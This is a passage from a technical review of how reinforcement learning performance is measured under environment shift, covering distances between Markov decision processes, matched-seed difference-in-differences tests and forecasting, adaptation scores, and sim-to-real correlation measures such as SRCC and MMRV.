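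The third case is still a problem. The formula takes the maximum over actions, so D can be large if an action the policy never chooses leads to the changed region. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) describes a version that averages over the policy's own actions, which gives zero in this case.

Earlier researchers had used the one-environment formula across environments without proving that it still behaved like a distance. Tao and colleagues prove that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, even when the environments have different states and actions. They also prove that when the states and actions are the same, the distance between a state and its counterpart never exceeds a limit based on total variation. This limit becomes the simulation lemma's bound when the largest differences in reward and dynamics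 are substituted into it, so the bisimulation distance gives a bound at least as tight as the lemma's.

It is much harder to compute, though, because the calculation compares every state in one environment with every state in the other and needs the transition probabilities. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. With 20 states, γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, keeping the error below 1 with 95% probability requires about 72 billion samples for each state-action pair. Far fewer would usually be enough in practice, but without the guarantee.

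### Mazes in which distance did not predict transfer

Comparing two whole environments requires combining the distances between their states into a single number. *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) proposed two ways to do this. The Hausdorff version measures the distance from each state to its closest counterpart in the other environment and takes the largest of these distances. The Kantorovich version is a Wasserstein distance that gives every state equal weight.

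*Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such numbers predict how well knowledge transfers from one maze to another. Its eight conditions combine two maze sizes, two goal rewards (1 or 100), and source mazes with or without random rotation. Each condition has one target maze and 100 source mazes with randomly placed obstacles.

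Ashcraft and colleagues trained an agent in a source maze, where it stored an estimated return for every state and action. They carried these estimates over to the target maze, let the agent continue learning, and counted the episodes it completed in the first 2,500 steps. If distance predicted transfer, the correlation between distance and performance would be clearly negative.

Across all conditions combined, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. No combination of distance and transfer method gave a consistent negative correlation across the separate conditions either. The best results came from Song and colleagues' distance in the small mazes, where the Kantorovich version had correlations of −0.37 to −0.49, compared with −0.26 to 0.17 in the large mazes.

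Song and colleagues' distance fails on the pooled data partly because it depends on the scale of the reward. Raising the reward from 1 to 100 increases the distance proportionally but had no significant effect on transfer, so pooling the two conditions mixes short and long distances that have similar results. Calibration is meant to solve this problem. However, reward scale can't explain the weak correlations within the large mazes, where the reward was constant.

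### Why the two studies disagree

Birkbeck and colleagues studied how much a policy loses immediately after the environment changes, whereas the agents in the maze study kept learning. Further learning can make up for a bad start, and the number of episodes an agent completes depends on how quickly it recovers. One transfer method in the maze study also averaged 84% to 87% of optimal performance in all eight conditions, whatever the distance, which left little variation for a distance to predict.

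The changes also differed in kind. In the CHIRPs tests, the goal moved further away or the errors grew, so a larger distance usually meant a more severe version of the same problem. Random obstacles don't get steadily worse in this way. A single block on the shortest route can force a long detour, while ten blocks in a corner that the agent never enters do not reduce its return. A measure that weights all states equally will rank the ten blocks as the bigger change.

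A third difference is that Song and colleagues compute their distance from the best match between states, so two mazes can be close because one resembles a rearranged copy of the other. That helps if the transfer method rearranges the agent's knowledge in the same way, but a frozen policy is applied without any such rearrangement.

Ashcraft and colleagues say their summary distance was not useful because it reduced many state distances to one number. The state distances themselves did improve transfer when used to decide which estimates to copy where. The best method based on Song and colleagues' distance averaged only 14% to 46% of optimal performance, and the best method based on Ashcraft and colleagues' state distances did far better.

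The two results are compatible. CHIRPs provides fairly good evidence that distance predicts immediate loss as one kind of change increases within one benchmark, while the maze study provides good evidence against assuming the same for arbitrary pairs of environments or for agents that continue to learn.

### When the direction of the change matters

A small experiment in *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (Banse, Renganathan and Jungers, 2024) produced both outcomes. The paper's metric compares whole sequences of states. The distance between two sequences is 1 if they differ at the first state, 1/2 if they first differ at the second, 1/4 if they first differ at the third, and so on. The distance between two environments is the Wasserstein distance between their probability distributions over sequences, calculated from these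 sequence distances.

Banse and colleagues used a target grid of 10 by 10 cells, where an agent's chosen move succeeded with probability 0.5 and otherwise took it in one of the other three directions. They trained agents in 100 other versions of the grid, with success probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then measured how much the transferred knowledge improved an agent's initial performance in the target grid.

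The distance correlated strongly with this head start when moves were less reliable in training than in the target grid. When moves were more reliable in training, transfer always helped, whatever the distance, because the policy learned in training was also optimal in the target.

The grid's move probabilities may explain why. If a chosen move succeeds with probability 0.1, each of the other three directions has a probability of 0.3. Pressing "right" is then less likely to move the agent right than pressing any other button, and an agent trained there learns habits that are harmful in the target grid. At 0.25, all four buttons have the same effect. Above that, pressing towards the goal is the best choice, and making moves more reliable doesn't change this. The loss depends on whether the probabilities have passed a point where the best action changes, while a distance measures only how far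 they have moved.

The metric also gives little weight to later differences. A difference that first appears after eight steps has a weight of only 1/256, whereas a reward eight steps away keeps 66% of its value under this experiment's discount factor of 0.95. The metric does not account for rewards either, so Banse and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward distance, possibly from the work on EPIC.

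Carroll and Seppi argued in 2005 that no single measure of task similarity is best for all transfer problems, and later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

### Choosing among simulators of one network

Tao and colleagues have the most practical evidence in favour of distances. They first proved that if a policy is optimal in one environment, its regret in another is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest distance between matched states)

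For γ = 0.99, the bound of 2/(1 − γ) times the distance is 200 times the distance, so it is useful only if the environments are almost identical. Tao and colleagues tested the bound on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and it held in all 100 trials for each of three discount factors. A comparison measure based on Song and colleagues' work sometimes fell below the actual regret, so it can't serve as a guarantee. Twice the distance, without the factor 1/(1 − γ), never fell below the regret in these trials and was much closer to it, but Tao and colleagues have no proof that this always holds.

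Tao and colleagues then studied a real wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. They built hundreds of candidate simulators from its recorded data, computed each one's distance from the real network, and trained an agent in each. When they ran the trained policies on the real network, the loss in data throughput relative to the best policy rose roughly in proportion to the distance. A simpler distance based on total variation showed the same trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly. They attribute this to the fact that it measures differences only one step ahead.

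The method suited this problem partly because the candidates all modeled the same network, with the same states, actions and rewards, so their distances had the same units. Tao and colleagues also needed only to rank the simulators, which they could do without calibration and before training any agents. To forecast the actual loss in throughput, they would first have had to measure some policies on the real network.

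## Shifts introduced while the agent is running

An environment can also change while an agent is running in it, for example when dirt builds up on a camera lens. The experimenter can then track scores over time, instead of taking one average per environment, to see how quickly performance falls and whether it recovers.

A single average hides how an agent's return changes over time. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three agents under a shift that worsens with every episode. All three have an average return of 10. The first agent's return stays at 10, the second's falls slowly (say from 12 to 8), and the third's falls steeply (say from 16 to 4). The averages give no reason to prefer any of them, although the third agent has the lowest return by the end and is still declining.

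### A matched copy without the shift

Fujimoto and colleagues compare their controlled test to a car crash test. The experimenter takes a frozen policy, runs two copies of it with the same random seeds, and disturbs one copy from a chosen episode onwards. The effect of the shift is the difference-in-differences:

effect = (disturbed copy after − before) − (undisturbed copy after − before)

Suppose the disturbed copy's average return falls from 20 to 12 and the undisturbed copy's falls from 20 to 19. The effect of the disturbance is then −8 − (−1) = −7. Comparing the disturbed copy only with its own past would give −8, which includes the 1-point drop that would have happened without the disturbance.

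In a deterministic environment, copies with the same seeds behave identically until the shift. The two "before" terms then cancel, and the effect is 12 − 19 = −7. The undisturbed copy shows what the other would have done without the shift. Medical researchers can't make this comparison, because the same patient can't both take a drug and not take it. They have to assume that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment (the parallel trends assumption). Matched copies in a deterministic simulator always satisfy this assumption.

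Fujimoto and colleagues plot the raw returns, the difference between the copies at each episode, and the running total of these differences. They prefer the algorithm with the higher running total at the end. As with a generalisation gap, the raw returns matter too, because an agent that already gets the minimum score cannot score any lower.

### Forecasts when nobody controls the shift

In real use, nobody chooses when a shift happens, and there is usually no undisturbed copy. For this case, Fujimoto and colleagues forecast each agent's performance from its recent scores, using Holt's damped trend method:

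forecast h episodes ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

The level and trend are running estimates of the current score and of how much it changes per episode. The damping factor φ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the trend with each further episode forecast. With a level of 10, a trend of −0.5 and φ = 0.9, the forecast is 7.1 after ten episodes and approaches 5.5 in the long run. Without damping, it would be 5 after ten episodes and −40 after a hundred.

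Each forecast has a 99% prediction interval, a range that should contain the future score 99% of the time. The level is 99% because 95% intervals from this kind of forecast tend to be too narrow. One algorithm counts as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap over the next 100 episodes.

The forecast assumes that conditions will continue much as before, so it can't predict a new kind of shift. Fujimoto and colleagues also treat a narrow interval as a good sign, but it isn't always one. In the Atari game Breakout, stronger attacks narrowed PPO's interval because the agent no longer reached its highest scores.

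### Attacked games and replaced teammates

Fujimoto and colleagues tested A2C and PPO agents trained on nine Atari games. Each agent played 100 games with each of ten seeds. From the 50th game onwards, the fast gradient sign method altered the images shown to one copy of each agent to mislead it.

Returns clearly differed from those of the undisturbed copy once the attack strength ε reached 0.5. Under attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse, and its cumulative losses were much larger in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the attacks did not reduce A2C's cumulative return.

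When the attacks came at random, PPO had higher forecasts than A2C, reversing their order under constant attacks, although the intervals were clearly separate only in Pong. A likely reason is that PPO does better whenever the image is clean, since it outscores A2C in all nine games when there are no attacks. If PPO scores 20 in a clean game and 2 in an attacked one, while A2C scores 12 and 6, PPO has the higher average as long as attacks affect fewer than two thirds of the games. Robustness to a constant attack therefore doesn't reliably predict performance under an occasional one.

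The forecasts probably added little in this second test. The policies were frozen and the probability of an attack stayed the same, so there was no reason for performance to trend downwards. Forecasting should be more useful for a shift that grows, such as wear in a motor.

The other experiment used PowerGridworld, a simulated power system in which five PPO agents each control a building and share a penalty if the voltage leaves its permitted range. Halfway through, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced some of the agents with agents from another group of five that had reached a similar score. Replacing one or two had little effect, but replacing three sharply reduced performance. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one reduced performance much more than replacing three with trained agents from the other group. The effect therefore depended on the kind of replacement as well as the number,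 as it did with the distractors in *KAGE-Bench*.

All of these results use ten random seeds, which vary the test runs but not the training. The PowerGridworld result comes from one original group and one group of replacements, so another pair of groups might tolerate more or fewer substitutions.

### How much depends on the seeds

The exact cancellation requires a deterministic environment, which Fujimoto and colleagues name as a weakness of their method. Sticky actions, for example, would make an Atari game random. Even with identical seeds, results may differ on a graphics processor because some fast algorithms perform their calculations in a varying order.

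Runs with the same seed can also start episodes differently. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two agents with networks of different sizes and one random number generator for the whole experiment. Creating the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two agents begin in different places. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators fixes this. Even then, if the disturbed copy dies after 80 steps and the other plays for 100, their next episodes may start differently, so it is safer to reset the environment's seed at every episode.

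A random environment doesn't make the comparison invalid, however. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, points out that runs with matched seeds and runs with independent seeds both give the right answer on average. Matching only reduces the noise, and only if results under the same seed are positively correlated. If the two groups vary equally and the correlation is ρ, then

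equivalent number of independent runs = number of matched runs / (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, 44 matched runs are as informative as 440 independent ones. Matching makes no difference if the correlation is zero and makes the estimate worse if the correlation is negative.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing government policies with and without a basic income over 22 seeds. The correlations between matched runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With matching, the 95% confidence interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero. When Sharma treated the same runs as independent, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

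Determinism therefore matters less than Fujimoto and colleagues' assumption suggests. When runs are not deterministic, the undisturbed copy no longer shows how each run would have gone without the disturbance, but averaging over enough runs still gives the average effect.

### Agents that go on learning

If the agent keeps learning after the shift, its performance may recover, so the initial drop and the recovery need separate measures. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent to open a door with one of two keys. After 500,000 steps they changed which key worked. The agent's reward fell to 0.05, rose to 0.22 after one episode of further learning, and levelled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 more steps.

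Papers that change the environment while the agent is running can use the same name for different measures. In *NovGrid*, "resilience" is how much better the trained agent does than a random one in the changed environment, before it adapts, so higher is better. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), it is the drop from the agent's best earlier performance, so lower is better. If an agent's score falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and random actions earn nothing, its resilience is 0.05 by the first definition and 0.85 by the second.

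The size of the first drop is also a poor guide to how long recovery takes. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, trained agents to gather materials and craft a pogo stick in a grid world, then changed the rules. These are the results for a PPO agent that succeeded in every episode before the change:

| Change | Success just after | Steps to adapt | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 0% | 114,240 | 97% |
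| The crafting table is on fire | 0% | 127,200 | 96% |
| Fences surround the trees | 0% | 701,760 | 92% |

All three changes reduced success to zero, but adapting to the fences took about six times as long as adapting to the axe.

Performance may also depend on whether the agent is told about the change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that changes physical parameters on a schedule, with or without notifying the agent. In one test, the pole in CartPole became heavier at every step. A planner that simulates possible futures before each action earned an average reward of 703 with notification and 149 without. A trained deep Q-network, which can't use the information in this way, earned 101 and 96. A comparison between agents is therefore fair only if they all receive the same notification.

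### Five shifts in one grid

Wibowo and colleagues changed each of the five shift components separately in the same environment. The agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target, and sees only nearby cells. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO agents for 400 episodes, introduced one shift at episode 250, and let the agents keep learning. They did five runs for each combination of method and shift, plus runs of each method without a shift.

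The table gives the average success rate over the last 50 episodes before the shift and over the 150 episodes after it.

| Component and change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shift | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Starting state: right side of the grid instead of the bottom | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Observations: the view is displaced by one cell along both axes | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Execution of the policy: the network's outputs are rounded | 87% | 82% | 81% |
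| Dynamics: the obstacles move one cell per step | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Reward: smaller rewards and penalties, but a higher cost per move | 75% | 63% | 68% |

DQN did best and PPO worst when the obstacles began to move, and the order was exactly reversed when the view was displaced. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that testing only one component would favour whichever method suits that component. There were only five runs, and several of the smaller differences are within the variation between them, but the reversals for DQN and PPO are large.

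The reward row shows a drop in success that could not happen with a frozen policy. Under the old rewards, it took 100,000 moves for the penalties to cancel the reward for reaching the target, but under the new ones it took only ten. The target and the definition of success stayed the same, so success fell only because the agents kept learning from the new rewards.

Comparing an agent with its earlier performance can also underestimate the damage, because an agent that is still learning would have improved without the shift. PPO's success rose from 73% to 81% after its outputs were rounded, but stayed below that of the PPO agents without a shift. DQN's average success over all 400 episodes was 68.7% without a shift and 63.9% with rounding. The first 250 episodes were the same, so the whole 4.8-point difference comes from the last 150, where the gap is 4.8 × 400/150, or about 13 points. Comparing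 DQN only with its own past gives a loss of 9 points. Difference-in-differences is therefore at least as useful for learning agents, provided the undisturbed copy keeps learning too.

### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine several measurements into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. The score uses the average performance before (pre) and after (post) the shift, the lowest performance after the shift (min), the performance at the end of the test (end), and the recovery time T. All performance values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

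The recovery time T is the time from the shift until performance reaches a chosen target after passing its lowest point. The target was 0.90 in the grid experiments. T is zero if performance never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the target. If the agent needs to recover but doesn't reach the target, T is H, the full length of the test period.

The first step combines the two averages:

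combined = post + w · (pre − post), where w = (1 − post) / (2 − post)

The score is then

score = √(combined × end) / [1 + (T/H) · (1 − (end − min)) · (1 − end)]

The denominator penalizes slow recovery. It is smaller if the agent has climbed far from its lowest point or ends near 1.

Suppose three agents have identical results after the shift, with an average of 0.6, a minimum of 0.3 and an end value of 0.8. None reaches the target of 0.90. They differ only in how well they did before the shift:

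| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Change in average | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Combined average | 0.686 | 0.600 | 0.514 |
| Denominator | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Agent A has the highest score despite losing a third of its performance. It outscores Agent C, which doubled its performance and avoided the penalty for slow recovery because it never fell below its earlier average.

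This happens because the combined average is a weighted average of performance before and after the shift. In the example, performance before the shift has a weight of 0.29, which rises towards one half as performance after the shift approaches zero. Wibowo and colleagues included the combined average because a measure of loss alone can't separate consistently good agents from consistently bad ones. But the average after the shift already separates them, and adding the earlier average gives an agent credit for success it no longer has.

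For example, in the grid experiments with the displaced view, DQN averaged 44% after the shift and A2C averaged 56%. Their combined averages were almost equal (0.644 for DQN and 0.643 for A2C) because DQN had done better before the shift. A2C still had the higher final score, 0.58 to 0.53, because it had a better end value and recovered slightly faster.

The average recovery times are also hard to interpret. Several are exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes. A run that never recovers counts as 150 episodes and a run that needs no recovery counts as zero, so five runs would average 90 if three never recovered and two needed no recovery. In that case, no agent took 90 episodes to recover. Reporting how many runs recovered and how long those runs took would be clearer. The target success rate of 0.90 is also well above PPO's rate before the shift, so a PPO agent could return to its old level and still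 count as unrecovered.

### The first episode after the change

The score leaves out the immediate drop, which is the change in performance before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. Two agents can have the same average, minimum and end value even if one fails at once and then improves, while the other copes at first and gets worse later. DQN followed the second pattern when its outputs were rounded. For a robot that could injure someone on its first attempt, the immediate drop matters more than the eventual recovery. Wibowo and colleagues therefore report it separately, and it is also the number most comparable with tests of frozen policies.

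The reported drops in success rate are a poor measure of the shift's immediate effect, because the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes. A single new episode can change that average by at most 1/50, or 0.02. The largest reported drop, for DQN with the new starting positions, is 0.020, the maximum possible, which means that a failure replaced a success in all five runs. It would be better to freeze a copy of the agent at the moment of the shift and test it over many episodes.

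The moving average delays the other measurements as well. Suppose an agent always succeeds before the shift, fails ten times after it and then always succeeds again. Its moving average falls to 0.80 and returns to 0.90 only in the 55th episode, so its recovery time is 55 episodes, although it stopped failing after ten. Episodes before the shift also contribute about 16% of the average after the shift.

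### Adapting without changing the weights

Some agents, such as RL², adapt from a record of their recent actions and rewards while their network's weights stay fixed. After a shift, the older part of that record can mislead them. An agent that remembers many successes with the yellow key may keep trying it after the lock has changed.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such agents, recommends measuring this directly:

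sensitivity to old records = return with valid records only − return with outdated records added

It also recommends testing both a change that makes old records useless and one in which the old environment comes back. An agent that remembers only the last few episodes can do very well in the first test but has to relearn the old environment from scratch in the second.

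## From simulator to real robot

When a policy trained in a simulator controls a real robot, the test environment is the physical world. In simulation, an experimenter can set gravity to 1.4 times its normal value and know exactly what changed. Nobody can set the dynamics of a real floor this way or describe them in full. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists many things that simulators simplify or leave out. Real joints flex and wear, and a battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors. Contact is also hard to model, because materials deform and friction changes with speed.

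Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's return between the two. The first is an environment distance and the second is a performance loss. For the dynamics, they define the reality gap as

dynamics gap = average of D(simulated next states, real next states)

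where D is a measure of how different two distributions are, and the average runs over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. In practice, experimenters can only approximate this. They can't return a real robot to exactly the same state a thousand times, so they usually observe one next state for each state and action, not a distribution.

As with other environment distances, a large reality gap need not mean a large performance gap.

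### Replaying recorded actions

One way to measure a simulator's error is to record what a real robot did, carry out the same actions in the simulator, and compare the resulting states. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result the offline replay error:

replay error = (1/T) · Σ ‖simulated state − real state‖²

The sum runs over the T steps of the recording. Once the recording exists, the test needs no more time on the robot.

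If each command moves a simulated cart 10 cm but the real cart only 9 cm, the simulated cart is 1 cm ahead after one command, 2 cm after two and 3 cm after three. The replay error over those three commands is (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or 4.7 cm². After ten commands it is 38.5 cm², although the simulator is still off by only 1 cm per command. Replay errors are therefore comparable only for recordings of similar length.

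Replay error can also be a poor predictor of performance loss, because the policy can't react during the replay. A policy that observes the cart's position could give one more command and still reach its goal. Performance loss can also be large when replay error is small. If the recorded robot never touched a wall, the replay doesn't test how the simulator models collisions, which may be where the policy fails.

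*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a policy's trajectories in simulation and on the real robot. It lists this separately from the difference in success rates, since a robot can succeed equally often in both while moving differently.

### Nine navigation policies in one room

Developers often want to know whether the policy that does best in simulation will also do best on the robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) to answer this. It is the Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores x and their real scores y:

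SRCC = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores. A value near 1 means that better simulated scores go with better real ones.

Kadian and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator called Habitat to train nine policies to drive to a given point in an unfamiliar building. The policies differed in their cameras and in the simulator settings used for training. The researchers then placed cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three arrangements and made a 3D scan of each, so they could test the policies in the real room and in a simulated copy. Each policy drove five routes per arrangement, three times each. That made 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

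A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. A second score also rewarded short routes. A successful run scored the shortest path length divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed run scored zero.

With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the real robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. A major cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stopped. Some policies had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut.

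Kadian and colleagues then tested the policies with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest without sliding or noise. The last row of the table follows from their published scores for each policy.

| Measure | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, route score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
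| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, route score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Average absolute gap, route score | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The tuned correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies. They are also uncertain, since with nine policies the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.844. Still, much of the improvement is likely to carry over to other policies, because the sliding has a clear physical explanation.

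The noise-free simulator predicted best, which is surprising because real robots don't move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model did not match the real robot. But among policies trained without sliding, those trained with more noise did better on the robot with all three types of camera input. For example, policies using a depth camera had a route score of 0.74 with more noise and 0.59 with less. The best simulator settings for training can therefore differ from the best ones for testing.

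### Right order, wrong scores

Some ranking mistakes matter more than others. Choosing a policy that succeeds 79% of the time over one that succeeds 80% of the time costs almost nothing. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure from the SIMPLER simulation benchmark, takes this into account. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, their violation is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, it is zero. The MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all N policies:

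MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of trials on a real robot. The table compares three simulators.

| Simulator | A | B | C | Correlation | MMRV | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores 10 points too low | 70% | 50% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 10 points |
| All scores half the real ones | 40% | 30% | 25% | 1 | 0 | 31.7 points |
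| B and C exchanged | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.067 | 6.7 points |

In the first simulator, the correlation is perfect and there are no ranking errors, but every score is 10 points too low. A company that requires 75% success would reject policy A based on its simulated score, although A meets the requirement on the real robot. The third simulator has the smallest average gap but the only ranking error. MMRV and correlation are therefore useful for choosing between policies, while the absolute gap matters for deciding whether a policy is good enough to use.

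Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, found nearly the same pattern as in the first row. They trained three policies by imitation from human demonstrations on a real robot arm, then tested them on the arm and in a simulated copy of its workspace. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 for putting a block into a bowl and 0.99 for putting fruit on a plate, and the MMRV was zero for both. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case, where the two were equal. Each policy had 15 trials per task, so a single trial changed the success rate by 6.7 points.

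The shift in this study is the reverse of the one in Kadian's. The policies learned from real camera images, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment. Their lower scores in simulation may partly reflect a visual shift and don't mean that the policies lost performance on the robot.

### Strong and weak correlations since 2023

Most recent studies of sim-to-real correlation use robot arms and policies trained by imitation. These studies provide good evidence about whether simulators predict real performance, but weaker evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn to exploit a simulator's faults over millions of training steps.

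Choosing a policy by its score on a general benchmark can be worse than choosing at random. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares performance on real robots with performance on CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tasks, and finds a correlation of −0.475, so policies that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. With simulations built to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

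Soft objects are especially difficult to simulate. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested imitation policies in the widely used simulator IsaacLab and in their own simulator, which models a soft object as many small masses joined by springs. For threading a rope through a clip, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the real robot was 0.237 in IsaacLab and 0.901 in their simulator. For pushing a rigid T-shaped block, the correlation was 0.649 in IsaacLab and 0.915 in their simulator. The researchers could not get IsaacLab to simulate a plush toy stably enough to include it in the comparison.

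The simulator's appearance mattered as well as its physics. Zhang and colleagues normally adjust the colours of their simulated images to match the robot's cameras. Without this step, the correlation for pushing the block fell from 0.915 to 0.529. Changing the friction instead lowered it only to 0.905.

Their results also show how MMRV can be misleading. In the rope task, IsaacLab had a lower MMRV (0.270) than their own simulator without colour matching (0.343), even though its correlation was much worse (0.237 compared with 0.714). Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly all policies did badly in IsaacLab, which left fewer chances for ranking errors.

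*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated scenes automatically from videos of real ones. Over seven tasks, its average correlation was 0.911 and its average MMRV was 0.018. Under the same conditions, the average correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier system, was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better if the policies first get a little training on its simulated images, but the comparison excluded such training for both systems.

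Training on simulated demonstrations raised one policy's success rate from 28% to 46% on the real robot and from 30% to 61% in simulation. The gap between the two success rates therefore grew from 2 to 15 percentage points, even though the policy became much better on the real robot.

Correlations can also vary by kind of task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated scores with 752 real attempts to pick up objects and reports a correlation of 0.96. The results for opening and closing things are also positive but more uncertain, because there were fewer real attempts. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation for success is 0.96 on general manipulation tasks but 0.74 across all tasks.

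*X2Real* reports these figures for a single policy, so they indicate whether tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality, but not which policy to choose. Similar success rates can also hide different behaviour. For example, the policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation than in reality.

### How few policies and trials there are

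Many of these correlations were calculated from very few policies. Sato and colleagues used three, and Ranawaka and colleagues used five for four of their tasks and three for the others. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from five policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.99. With three policies, the approximation doesn't give an interval. Agreement across several tasks strengthens the evidence, but less so if the same policies appear in each.

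Adding versions of a policy saved at different stages of training, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives more data points, but these versions are closely related. A few very bad early versions can also produce a high correlation without showing that the simulator can separate the good versions from one another.

Each real score is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 to 27 trials for each saved version. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Robot trials may therefore rank two policies in the wrong order even when their scores differ by 10 points, and a simulator that ranks them correctly will then appear wrong.

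### Comparing failures by type of change

A simulator can predict the effects of some changes much better than others, and a single correlation can hide this. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests this with five vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Across nine tasks, the researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instructions or the object handled. They ran 20 simulated trials but only five real ones for each combination of policy, task and type of change. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success for three simulators.

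| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Layout | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Wording | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| New objects | 0.81 | not tested | 0.88 |

REALM had the highest average, but VLA-Arena was almost perfect for changes in wording and very poor for changes in appearance. The exact figures are unreliable because they are based on five policies, though the largest differences are too big to dismiss.

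The researchers also measured which changes did the most harm to each policy:

sensitivity = (highest success − success under this change) / (highest success − lowest success)

The highest and lowest values are those across the types of change. If a policy's success rates under four types of change are 80%, 60%, 70% and 40%, its sensitivities are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1.

On the real robot, new objects were the most harmful change (average sensitivity 1.00), followed by layout (0.68), wording (0.24) and appearance (0.01). The order was the same in REALM. In VLA-Arena, layout was the most harmful (1.00) and new objects were much less harmful (0.30). A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore work on the wrong weakness, even though VLA-Arena ranked the policies fairly well when the objects were new.

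Sensitivity doesn't measure the size of the harm. The worst change has a sensitivity of 1 whether it lowers success from 80% to 40% or from 80% to 76%, so the original success rates are still necessary.

A small amount of extra training on REALM's simulated demonstrations raised the average rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.70 to 0.875. This adapts the policies to the simulator but doesn't make the simulator more accurate. REALM warns that too much of this training can hide how well a policy generalises, because the policy starts to repeat fixed movements.

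### A reinforcement learning controller on a boat

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) tests a PPO policy that controls the two thrusters of a 1.35-metre boat that collects floating waste. The policy trained in one simulator for about ten minutes and was then tested, without further learning, in a second simulator (Gazebo) and on the real boat.

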